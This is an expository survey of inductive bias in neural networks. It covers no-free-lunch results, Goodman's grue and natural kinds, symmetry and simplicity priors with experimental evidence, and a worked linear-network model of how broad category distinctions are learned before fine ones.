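# How learned models generalise over kinds: inductive biases, where they come from and how far they can be predicted

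## Why data alone never settle how a model generalises

Generalisation is commonly defined as the transfer of knowledge or skills from particular instances to new contexts, and *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition. In machine learning, the instances are the training data, and a model does the generalising. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit those data. A model that has learned to tell cats from dogs in ten thousand photographs must also classify new photographs. A language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text, must continue sentences that nobody has written.

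The training data limit how a model generalises but don't fully determine it. Many different rules agree on every photograph in a training set but disagree on a new one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these rules over another that fits the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote in their 1995 survey as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. A bias in this sense need not be a fault, because a learner without one could only repeat its training data.

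In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and have to guess which other strings are. This single example supports different guesses. One learner proposes "3,4 -> 5", having read the example as consecutive numbers. Another proposes "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example.

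### Counting what the data leave open

The same thing happens with more data, and in a small enough world we can count exactly how many possibilities remain. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) do this with bowls of oatmeal in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible bowls. A rule for which bowls are tasty labels each of the eight as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

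Suppose the learner has tried six of the eight bowls and found none of them tasty. Each label rules out half of the rules that were still standing, so six labels bring 256 down to 4. The two bowls left over have the bit patterns 110 and 111, and the four surviving rules treat them in every possible way:

| Rule still standing | Bowl 110 | Bowl 111 | Mistakes of a learner that guesses "no" twice |
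|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 0 of 2 |
| B | no | yes | 1 of 2 |
| C | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| D | yes | yes | 2 of 2 |

For each untried bowl, two of the surviving rules predict "yes" and two predict "no". Counting rules therefore doesn't support guessing "no" for both bowls, as most people would after six bad breakfasts. A learner that guesses "yes" twice, or one of each, gets the same four scores, one per rule, in a different order, so every set of guesses averages one mistake in two, the same as flipping a coin.

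A bigger sample does not change this. With twenty binary features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A learner that has seen the labels of a million of them still has to guess the other 48,576. There are 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules that fit everything it has seen, and exactly half of them assign the label "yes" to any given unseen input.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) sets out the general form of this count, the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). If every possible labelling of the inputs has equal weight, and learners are scored only on inputs outside their training set, then every learning algorithm has the same expected error, which is one half for yes/no questions. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, each beats the other on equally many possible labellings. Under these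 assumptions, even cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the method that predicts it best, does no better on average than choosing the method that predicts it worst.

Algorithms are not all equally good in practice, and Wolpert did not claim that they are. His result that they tie on average depends on weighting all labellings equally. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, this weighting assumes that the label of each unseen input is a fair coin toss, whatever the learner has seen so far. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so all methods tie there. Without that assumption, they still hold the weaker claim that for any fixed procedure from data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly while another procedure does well. This claim seems to us independent of any view about the world's regularity, and it is enough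 to show that every such learner has a bias that makes it do badly in some situations.

Real problems look far more structured than functions drawn at random from all possible functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. Very few strings can be compressed much. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most 2⁻¹⁹, about one in half a million. The labels of real datasets, however, can be compressed a great deal. If a trained network predicts the labels well, one can store the network and a short list of corrections in place of the labels. Goldblum and colleagues did this for standard image collections and for tables of data from many fields. On the image collections, they could reject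 the hypothesis that the labels were random with extremely high confidence.

A learner that favours regular functions can therefore beat chance on many real problems at once. It is less clear how far this advantage extends, because knowing that the data have a short description is not enough to identify it. In the oatmeal example, "no bowl is tasty" and "only the bowl with all three features is tasty" are both short rules that fit the six labels, but they give different labels to bowl 111.

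### Green, grue and kinds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1955. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

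Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts from, an argument Scott Aaronson retells in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). "Green" seems simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose "bleen" swaps the colours in "grue", so that it means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" (grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen). The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of grammatical form can pick out the right one.

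Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that their past instances support guesses about new cases. He attributed this to entrenchment, since people have long used "green" in successful predictions but have hardly used "grue". Cameron Buckner, who applies the riddle to neural networks in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), discusses another explanation, that evolution shaped human perception to respond to some properties and ignore others. Neither explanation automatically applies to a machine. A network did not evolve, and whatever makes one description simpler than another for it has to come from its design or training.

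Projection also depends on the class of things over which one projects. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is good evidence that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are. Copper is a kind, a category whose members share many properties, so learning about one member supports guesses about the others, whereas the men in the room are merely a collection. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the same contrast between "water", "dog" and "hurricane" and "round and green things". Quine (1969), who connected Goodman's riddle to kinds, added that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. For example, "raven" supports projection, but "non-raven" includes shoes, clouds and prime numbers. Philosophers still disagree about what kinds are, but one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia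 of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, that they are clusters of properties, is nearly sufficient for studying learning.

Property induction means extending a property from one thing to others, more strongly within its kind than outside it. For example, people apply a fact about robins more readily to sparrows than to other animals. In the oatmeal example, suppose a learner assumes that hot bowls and cold bowls are two kinds, each uniformly tasty or uniformly not. Only 4 of the 256 rules fit this assumption, so one label from each kind determines the learner's predictions for all eight bowls. If taste in fact depends on smell, the learner will be confidently wrong and unable to correct itself, because none of those 4 rules takes smell into account.

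### Where a bias comes from

In a neural network the assumption is rarely so explicit. A network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture is the arrangement of those units, and its optimiser is the procedure that gradually changes the weights to reduce errors on the training data. The architecture, optimiser and starting weights all affect which solution the network reaches among those that fit the data. The data it was trained on earlier also have an effect, as does a language model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers.

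*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes learning as movement through the possible states of the network. The bias lies both in where the network starts and in which other states it can readily reach from there, given its learning procedure and its data. The network may therefore be able to represent a solution but be practically unable to reach it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate on language models and linguistics, makes the related argument that in large networks the hard limits on what they can represent matter less than soft preferences within those limits. It compares these preferences to a prior in Bayesian statistics, an initial weighting of hypotheses that evidence can shift. A learner with a bad soft preference can recover if it sees enough data, unlike the oatmeal learner, who could consider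 only hot and cold.

An architectural prior is a bias that the network's design fixes before training. Even a small difference in design can have an effect. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They replaced the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, with adjustable curves. They tuned these curves on one dataset, froze them, and used them to train new models from scratch on the same dataset or another. Only 128 numbers carried over from the tuning to the new models. The experiments covered more than 6,000 models and seven datasets of English text, program code and school mathematics. For every dataset, curves tuned on it improved training or final performance on it. Curves tuned on English generally helped with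 code as well, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard design on both English and code.

Two of their checks make the result more convincing. Curves tuned on text with its words scrambled worked very poorly, so the useful ones must capture more than word frequencies. They also trained the standard design many times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data, so that a lucky run would not be mistaken for a better design. However, the models were small (40 to 120 million weights), and Teney and colleagues leave open whether the benefit persists in larger ones.

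A learned prior is a bias that a model acquired from earlier data and applies to new data. Pretraining is long training on broad data, and fine-tuning is a shorter round of training afterwards on a particular dataset. In-context learning is a change in a model's answers caused by examples in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. In both fine-tuning and in-context learning, the model already has biases when it receives a small new dataset. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a pretrained model as a learning algorithm. Given a small dataset, by fine-tuning or in the prompt, the model produces a function from inputs to outputs. The functions it tends to produce are its inductive bias. One can measure this bias without looking inside the model, by supplying many small datasets and recording how the model extends them.

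Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, much as a child might learn from many names what sort of thing a name tends to refer to. Griffiths and colleagues regard it as a main reason why pretrained networks can have quite different biases from networks trained from scratch. But learning biases this way can take a lot of data. They cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, and models limited to as many words as a person gets have less impressive linguistic abilities. They take this as evidence that the models start out without human-like biases.

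This matters most out of domain, when a model is applied to data of a different kind from its training data. The main mathematical theories of generalisation assume that test cases resemble training cases, and Ilievski and colleagues note that there are no guarantees in general when they do not.

### Designed or learned

Researchers have argued for decades about how much of a learner's bias a designer has to supply. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program with a fixed language for representing concepts can never learn the right concept if that language cannot express it. They proposed a framework in which the program would extend its own language. Griffiths and colleagues now argue that pretraining, especially with meta-learning, can supply biases toward rule-like behaviour that many had thought required explicit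 symbolic machinery. Teney and colleagues think there are still gains to be made through design.

A learner that acquires its bias from data still needs some bias to do so, because acquiring a bias means going from a limited set of examples to a general preference. Researchers still disagree about which biases must be designed, which can be learned, and how much and what sort of data learning them requires. The line between designed and learned biases is not always sharp. In the experiment by Teney and colleagues, training produced the 128 numbers, which are then part of the design for the model that receives them.

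The finished model shows only the combined effect of all these sources. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold most of them fixed and vary one, for example by giving the same architecture different pretraining or by repeating the same training with new seeds. The experimenter then tests the resulting models on cases where the candidate generalisations predict different outputs.

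## Priors present before training: symmetry and simplicity

Before a network sees any data, its design favours some functions over others. Designers choose some of these preferences, as when they build a known symmetry of the problem into the network. Networks also tend to favour simple functions, although nobody designed them to. Researchers have measured the effects of both preferences by varying them while keeping most other things fixed.

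### Symmetry and shared weights

A symmetry is a change to the input that alters the right answer in a known way, or not at all. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A function *f* is equivariant under a set of such changes if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every change *g* in the set and every input *x*, where g·x means "*x* after the change *g*". In other words, changing the input and then applying *f* gives the same result as applying *f* and then changing the output. If the right answer doesn't change, as with the molecule's energy, the condition becomes f(g·x) = f(x), which is called invariance.

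The most familiar equivariant design is the convolution, which applies the same few weights, called a filter, at every position of the input. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested it on a task that Gary Marcus devised in 1998. A network receives five binary digits and has to copy them. The training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0, and the test examples are all odd numbers, which end in 1, so the network never sees a 1 in the last position during training. People usually copy the odd numbers without trouble.

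A filter three digits wide is enough to show how a convolution solves this. Call its weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The output at position *i* is

yᵢ = a·xᵢ₋₁ + b·xᵢ + c·xᵢ₊₁

where digits beyond either end count as 0. The outputs for three inputs are:

| Input | Output for any filter | Output when a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 0 | c b a 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 c b a 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
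| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 c b | 0 0 0 0 1 |

Shifting the 1 one place to the right shifts the whole output one place to the right, whatever the weights are (apart from values that fall off the end). This is the equation above, with *g* as a shift. If the network trains on the second row alone, it needs c = 0, b = 1 and a = 0 to copy 00100 correctly, so this one example fixes all three weights. The network then also copies the third row correctly, although its training data never had a 1 in the last position.

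A fully connected network has a separate weight from each input to each output, 25 in all. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it carries. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the five weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. Mitchell and Bowers trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network 100 times each. Both copied all the training examples correctly, but on odd numbers, where the last input is 1, the convolutional network scored 100% and the fully connected one 12%.

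The convolution succeeds because it can represent fewer functions. The rule "copy the first four digits and always end with 0" also fits every training example, but no filter computes it. If that had been the right rule, the convolutional network would have failed however much data it had. Mitchell and Bowers describe a variant in which each position has its own arbitrary symbols and the output scrambles their order. Nothing justifies sharing weights across positions in that variant, and they expect that people would struggle with it too.

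Designers can also share weights across things other than positions. In another task, the network must tell word sequences like "ga ti ga" from sequences like "ga ti ti", and is tested only on new words. Mitchell and Bowers shared weights across words, so what the network learned about some words applied to the others, and it generalised to the new ones.

### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

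A network without built-in symmetry can still learn it from examples. Data augmentation helps by applying random symmetry transformations, such as rotations, to the training data. Many researchers therefore expect built-in symmetry to matter mainly when data are scarce.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this expectation on a physics problem. The network receives the shapes and positions of 3 to 10 falling and colliding rigid objects at two successive moments, and predicts where they will be at the next one. The physics doesn't depend on where the scene is or which way it faces, provided the direction of gravity turns with it. The correct function is therefore equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections of three-dimensional space. A simulator supplied 400,000 sequences of 96 time steps each.

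The experiment compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which the same four researchers had introduced in 2023. The latter keeps the general layout of a transformer but represents points, directions and rotations in a form that lets every layer preserve the symmetry. Both models have other built-in structure, because they treat the faces of the objects as an unordered set and move each object as a rigid whole. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one more symmetry to a design that already has others.

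With a fixed compute budget and little data, the equivariant model did much better than the standard transformer. The standard transformer became equally data-efficient when it was trained with data augmentation, passing over the same examples thousands of times with new random changes each time.

Augmentation made no difference when data were so plentiful that the network saw each example only once, and there the equivariant model kept an advantage. Brehmer and colleagues varied the training compute *C* from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations. They fitted the lowest error that each model could reach with a given budget:

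- standard transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

Over the tested range, the equivariant model's error was about half the standard transformer's. On the fitted curve, the standard transformer needs roughly 13 times as much compute to halve its error.

The practical value of this advantage is less clear. *C* is an idealised count of operations, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, partly because the equivariant model's code used the hardware less efficiently. The results are also weak evidence about far larger budgets, such as those of the largest language models of the time, which were about a million times the largest budget tested. Taken at face value, the two formulas imply that the ratio between the errors shrinks from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and that the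 curves meet near 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the data are also compatible with a gap that never closes.

The best-known decision against built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3's, in protein science. Its predecessor AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, uses a geometric form of attention whose results don't depend on how the whole protein is rotated. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this with a plainer design that works directly on atom coordinates, and was trained on randomly rotated examples instead. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit. But AlphaFold 3 also covers more types of molecule and generates structures by a different method, so comparing the two systems can't isolate the effect of symmetry. AlphaFold 3 is better evidence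 that a network can do well on a geometric problem without this symmetry built in.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a conclusion more favourable to built-in symmetry. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. They compared four designs that repeatedly pass information between atoms. One had no built-in rotational symmetry, and the other three had increasingly rich forms of it. Error fell faster with compute in the designs with richer symmetry, so the gap widened with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues had found a roughly constant gap. The ordering also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of actual training time instead of an idealised count of operations. Penalising networks during training for breaking the symmetry did not seem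 to bring the same benefits as building it in.

Some of this widening gap may have other causes, since the four designs also differ in how many atoms contribute to each exchange. The unconstrained network also got worse with depth, while the equivariant ones improved up to about 12 to 16 layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh varied the richness of the geometric features within a single design, and richer features again made error fall faster. However, every version of that design was equivariant, so this seems to us better evidence that rich geometric features help than that symmetry itself does. It remains unclear whether the two studies disagree because of their tasks or their architectures.

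Outside physics, augmentation and size have not reliably produced symmetry either. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) studied networks that mark out the objects in an image, and resized each object separately. If an object grows, its outline in the output should grow with it. Training on these images helped but didn't guarantee this, and neither did adding a penalty for violations.

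*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) measured how consistently pretrained image and speech models respond to changes such as a shift in hue, brightness or pitch. Larger models were often no more equivariant than smaller ones, and sometimes less. We would not extend this result to rotations in physics without further evidence, since precise information about hue may be of little use to an image model.

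A built-in symmetry can also reduce performance on the training distribution. The network in *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) helps draw samples from a family of probability distributions. A version that was equivariant under rescaling generalised better to modified families but performed somewhat worse on the family it was trained on. The suggested explanation is that the unconstrained version learns the typical scale of its training family, which helps on that family but hurts generalisation to others. If this is right, comparing scores on the training family alone would favour the design that generalises worse.

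### Counting the functions that random weights produce

A symmetry rules out some functions but usually leaves many that fit the data. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured which functions an ordinary network favours before any training. Their main test network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, like the oatmeal example but with seven features instead of three. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units each and could express almost all of these functions.

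The experiment sampled random weights up to ten billion times and recorded the resulting function each time. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened even in ten billion draws if all functions were equally likely. The functions' frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. On the fitted curve, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. The probabilities of the most and least common functions differ by an estimated 39 orders of magnitude.

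The common functions were also simple. Write P(f) for the probability that random weights produce the function *f*. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied a general result about mappings from inputs to outputs, which says that, up to a constant factor,

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f))

Here K(f) is the complexity of *f* in bits, and *a* is a positive number that depends on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, so ten more bits lower it by a factor of 1,024.

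Ideally K would be the Kolmogorov complexity of the function's list of outputs, but no procedure can compute this in general. The experiments instead use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how compressible a string is by roughly counting the new patterns that appear as one reads along it. The string here is the function's 128 outputs, listed in a fixed order. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a typical random string scores high.

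The bound can be understood by analogy with random computer programs. Suppose someone types random bits into a computer that runs the first complete program it finds. A particular ten-bit program comes up about once in 1,024 attempts, and a particular hundred-bit program about once in 2¹⁰⁰, so outputs with short programs are much more common. A network is not a general-purpose computer, but it meets the two conditions the bound relies on: many different settings of its weights produce the same function, and the rule that turns weights into functions has a short description. The bound shows that any strong bias must favour simple functions. It doesn't prove that a given network is biased; the evidence for that comes from the sampling.

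*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) later studied the preference for functions that give most inputs the same output. It proved that in very wide networks this preference grows with the number of layers of ReLU units (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero).

### Weakening the bias

These results leave open whether the simplicity bias is what makes networks generalise, since another property of the same networks could be responsible. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, changed the bias while keeping the architecture the same. They used networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

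The starting weights of these networks come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When σ is large, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then often get different outputs, and simple functions become less dominant. Increasing σ has hardly any effect on ReLU networks. One reason is that, ignoring constant terms, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a positive number changes the size of its output but not its sign, so the yes/no answer stays the same.

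Even with σ = 8, the largest value tested, the tanh network was far from neutral. Its simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This sounds like an overwhelming preference for simplicity, but there are also far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−aK), their total probability is about

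2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If a = 1, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another. If a is below 1, complex functions are collectively more likely than simple ones. With a = 0.8, for example, functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 20. In his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) gives a = 1 for the ordered regime and a < 1 for the chaotic one.

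Mingard and colleagues then trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance, in keeping with the no-free-lunch theorem. When the target function was simple, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ = 8. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

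Because both networks had the same architecture, training set and training procedure, the difference between them is good evidence that the untrained network's bias matters. But larger starting weights could also affect training in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that this bias explains the whole difference.

### Whether trained networks follow the prior

A stronger test is to predict from the untrained network what the trained one will do. Suppose that training did nothing except discard the functions that don't fit the training set *S*. The probability of ending up with a function *f* that fits would then be

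P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The relative odds of any two surviving functions would be the same as before training.

Mingard and colleagues used an averaged version of this formula. A function that gives the wrong output on a fraction ε of all inputs fits a random training set of *m* examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. They combined this factor, which depends only on the target and the amount of data, with the distribution of complexities they had measured in untrained networks. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions found in 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training-set sizes, and with both values of σ. For these small networks, someone who already knows the target can therefore predict roughly how complex the learned function will be without training any networks.

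For individual functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often training found a given function with an estimate of how often random sampling would find it among those that fit the training data. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. They used two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of optimisers, because the plain version did not reach zero training error on this task. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) extended the comparison to a series of standard networks and datasets, found that the two sets of probabilities again correlated well, and concluded that SGD is not the primary source of a network's inductive bias.

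The evidence from larger problems is less direct. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the full prediction for problems of this size, so the argument rests on their resemblance to the seven-input case. On two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), they found that larger starting weights made tanh networks generalise worse. On MNIST they also confirmed that larger starting weights made untrained networks more likely to produce complex functions. When they replaced a quarter or a half of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the network more biased towards simple functions had a smaller advantage.

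Researchers in this line of work treat the starting prior as only part of the explanation. Mingard and colleagues offer simplicity bias as an answer to why networks with so many weights generalise at all. They expect training itself to help explain why one good network outperforms another, especially through the way networks learn useful internal features. They also suggest that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

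Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is one such addition. In Mingard's thesis, it strengthened the preference for simple functions in a simplified network with discrete weights and significantly improved generalisation. Mingard also reports that SGD in wide networks approximates Bayesian inference, in which the training data update the prior as in the formula for P(f | S) above. He links the breakdown of this approximation to feature learning.

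### Simple in which language?

Any claim about simplicity faces the objection, which Goodman raised with "green" and "grue", that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. For example, a programming language could have a one-symbol name for a complicated function, whose Kolmogorov complexity in that language would then be tiny. A bound that refers to "simple" functions may therefore mean little until someone has chosen the language.

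The choice of programming language can matter when measuring the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a small function. A program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for very long strings, but the truth table of a function of seven binary inputs is only 128 bits long, and the translating program could easily be longer than that.

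How complex a function appears can depend heavily on the language used to describe it, as parity shows. The parity function indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. It takes one sentence to state, and a short program can generate its list of outputs by repeatedly appending a flipped copy of the list so far (0, 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on). Its description is much longer if it must be a list of conditions joined by "or", where each condition is a set of input values joined by "and". Changing any single digit of the input reverses the output, so each condition can cover only one input, and parity on seven digits needs 64 conditions of seven values each. Mingard's thesis measures complexity by the length of the shortest description of this second type. It shows that random weights in its simplified network are exponentially biased towards functions with short descriptions, and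 that the network cannot learn functions without them. Parity has no short description of this type, and it generalises badly.

Valle Pérez and colleagues answered the objection by testing several measures of complexity. Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity, they used the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. The probability of a function under random weights correlated with all of them, so the bias is not an artefact of one compression method. But the measures rank some functions differently, and the paper leaves open which of them best captures the regularities of the real world.

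We find it more convincing to reply that the sampling experiments measure P(f) directly, without any definition of simplicity, and use K only afterwards to summarise which functions were common. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights in effect determine a language. Researchers can discover that language by sampling, and can test a proposed measure of complexity by how well it predicts the samples. A measure invented to make one complicated function look simple would predict them badly.

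This reply makes the claim of simplicity bias testable, but it doesn't explain why the functions that networks favour so often suit real problems. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across many sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature. That may be right, but researchers also choose which problems to give to networks and how to encode them, and successes are more likely to be published than failures.

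## A small network whose generalisation over kinds can be calculated

The experiments with random weights measured what a network favours before it sees any data. A network also acquires biases as it learns, and these affect how it generalises the next fact. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for this whole process in one very simple type of network, which learns which properties belong to which items. Given a table of items and properties, their formulas predict which distinctions the network learns first and how far it extends a new property from one item to the others.

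The theory grew out of earlier simulations. In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland trained a network with several layers to predict the properties of animals and plants. Its internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items, although nobody had specified these groups in advance. Psychologists have long argued that infants and children also learn broad categories before finer ones. But the network and its training data were too complicated to show exactly why the groups emerged in this order.

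### The network and its data

Saxe and colleagues simplified the network until they could solve it. Each item has its own input unit, which is 1 when the network receives that item and 0 otherwise. The items are therefore all equally different from one another at the input. The signal passes through a hidden layer, a set of units between input and output, and reaches one output unit per property:

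h = W¹x and ŷ = W²h = W²W¹x

Here *x* is the input, *h* is the activity of the hidden layer, ŷ is the list of predicted properties, and W¹ and W² are tables of weights. After each item, training adjusts both tables slightly to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

The network is linear, since each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Despite its hidden layer, it can represent exactly the same functions as a shallow network, which has a single table of weights from input to output. Any difference in how the two networks generalise must therefore come from how they learn.

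The worked example in this section uses four items and seven properties. One property belongs to all four items, one to each pair, and one to each single item:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
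| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simulations in the paper's preprint (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) use the same pattern of ones and zeros, multiplied by a constant that cancels out of the projections below. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers in the rest of this section are calculated from the published formulas.

### Splitting the table into modes

The singular value decomposition, a standard operation on tables of numbers, rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode combines a pattern over the items, *v*, with a pattern over the properties, *u*. Its singular value, *s*, measures how strong the mode is. The table's entry for property *m* and item *i* is the sum, over all modes, of

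s · uₘ · vᵢ

The example has four modes:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

We can find these singular values by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon, one with the oak and one with the rose. For the mode that treats all items alike, we add these counts to get 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, we subtract the plants' counts to get 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, we use only those two items and get 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these sums. Broad distinctions have larger singular values because more items and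 properties contribute to them.

### Why broad distinctions come first

In the network with a hidden layer, a mode has to pass through two sets of weights. If its strength is c₁ in the first set and c₂ in the second, its overall strength is a = c₁c₂. Training changes each strength in proportion to the other:

τ · dc₁/dt = c₂(s − a) and τ · dc₂/dt = c₁(s − a)

where *t* is training time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. If both strengths start out small and equal, these equations combine into

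τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While *a* is close to zero, it grows slowly, because its growth is proportional to its current size. The growth is also proportional to *s*, so strong modes take off sooner. Starting from a small value a₀, the strength follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at *s*:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The time taken to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s. If every mode in the example starts at 0.0001, the network has half learned what all items share at t = 1.9τ, the distinction between animals and plants at 2.8τ, and the two finest distinctions at 4.6τ.

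In the shallow network, the corresponding equation is τ · db/dt = s − b, where *b* is the strength of the mode. A stronger mode also grows faster here, but it has further to grow, and the two effects cancel. All four modes are half learned at about 0.7τ, so the network never learns the broad distinctions before the fine ones.

With a hidden layer there is such a stage, and it produces systematic errors. The predictions for "can fly" are:

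| Modes learned | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, and animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each stage, the prediction is the average over the groups that the network can already tell apart. A quarter of the items can fly, and half of the animals can, so the prediction that salmon can fly rises to 0.5 before it falls to 0, although all the training data contradict it. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, which they could not have learned from experience. The total error over all items and properties never rises, because the mode that worsens the prediction about salmon improves other predictions by more. The shallow network never makes this error, since each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

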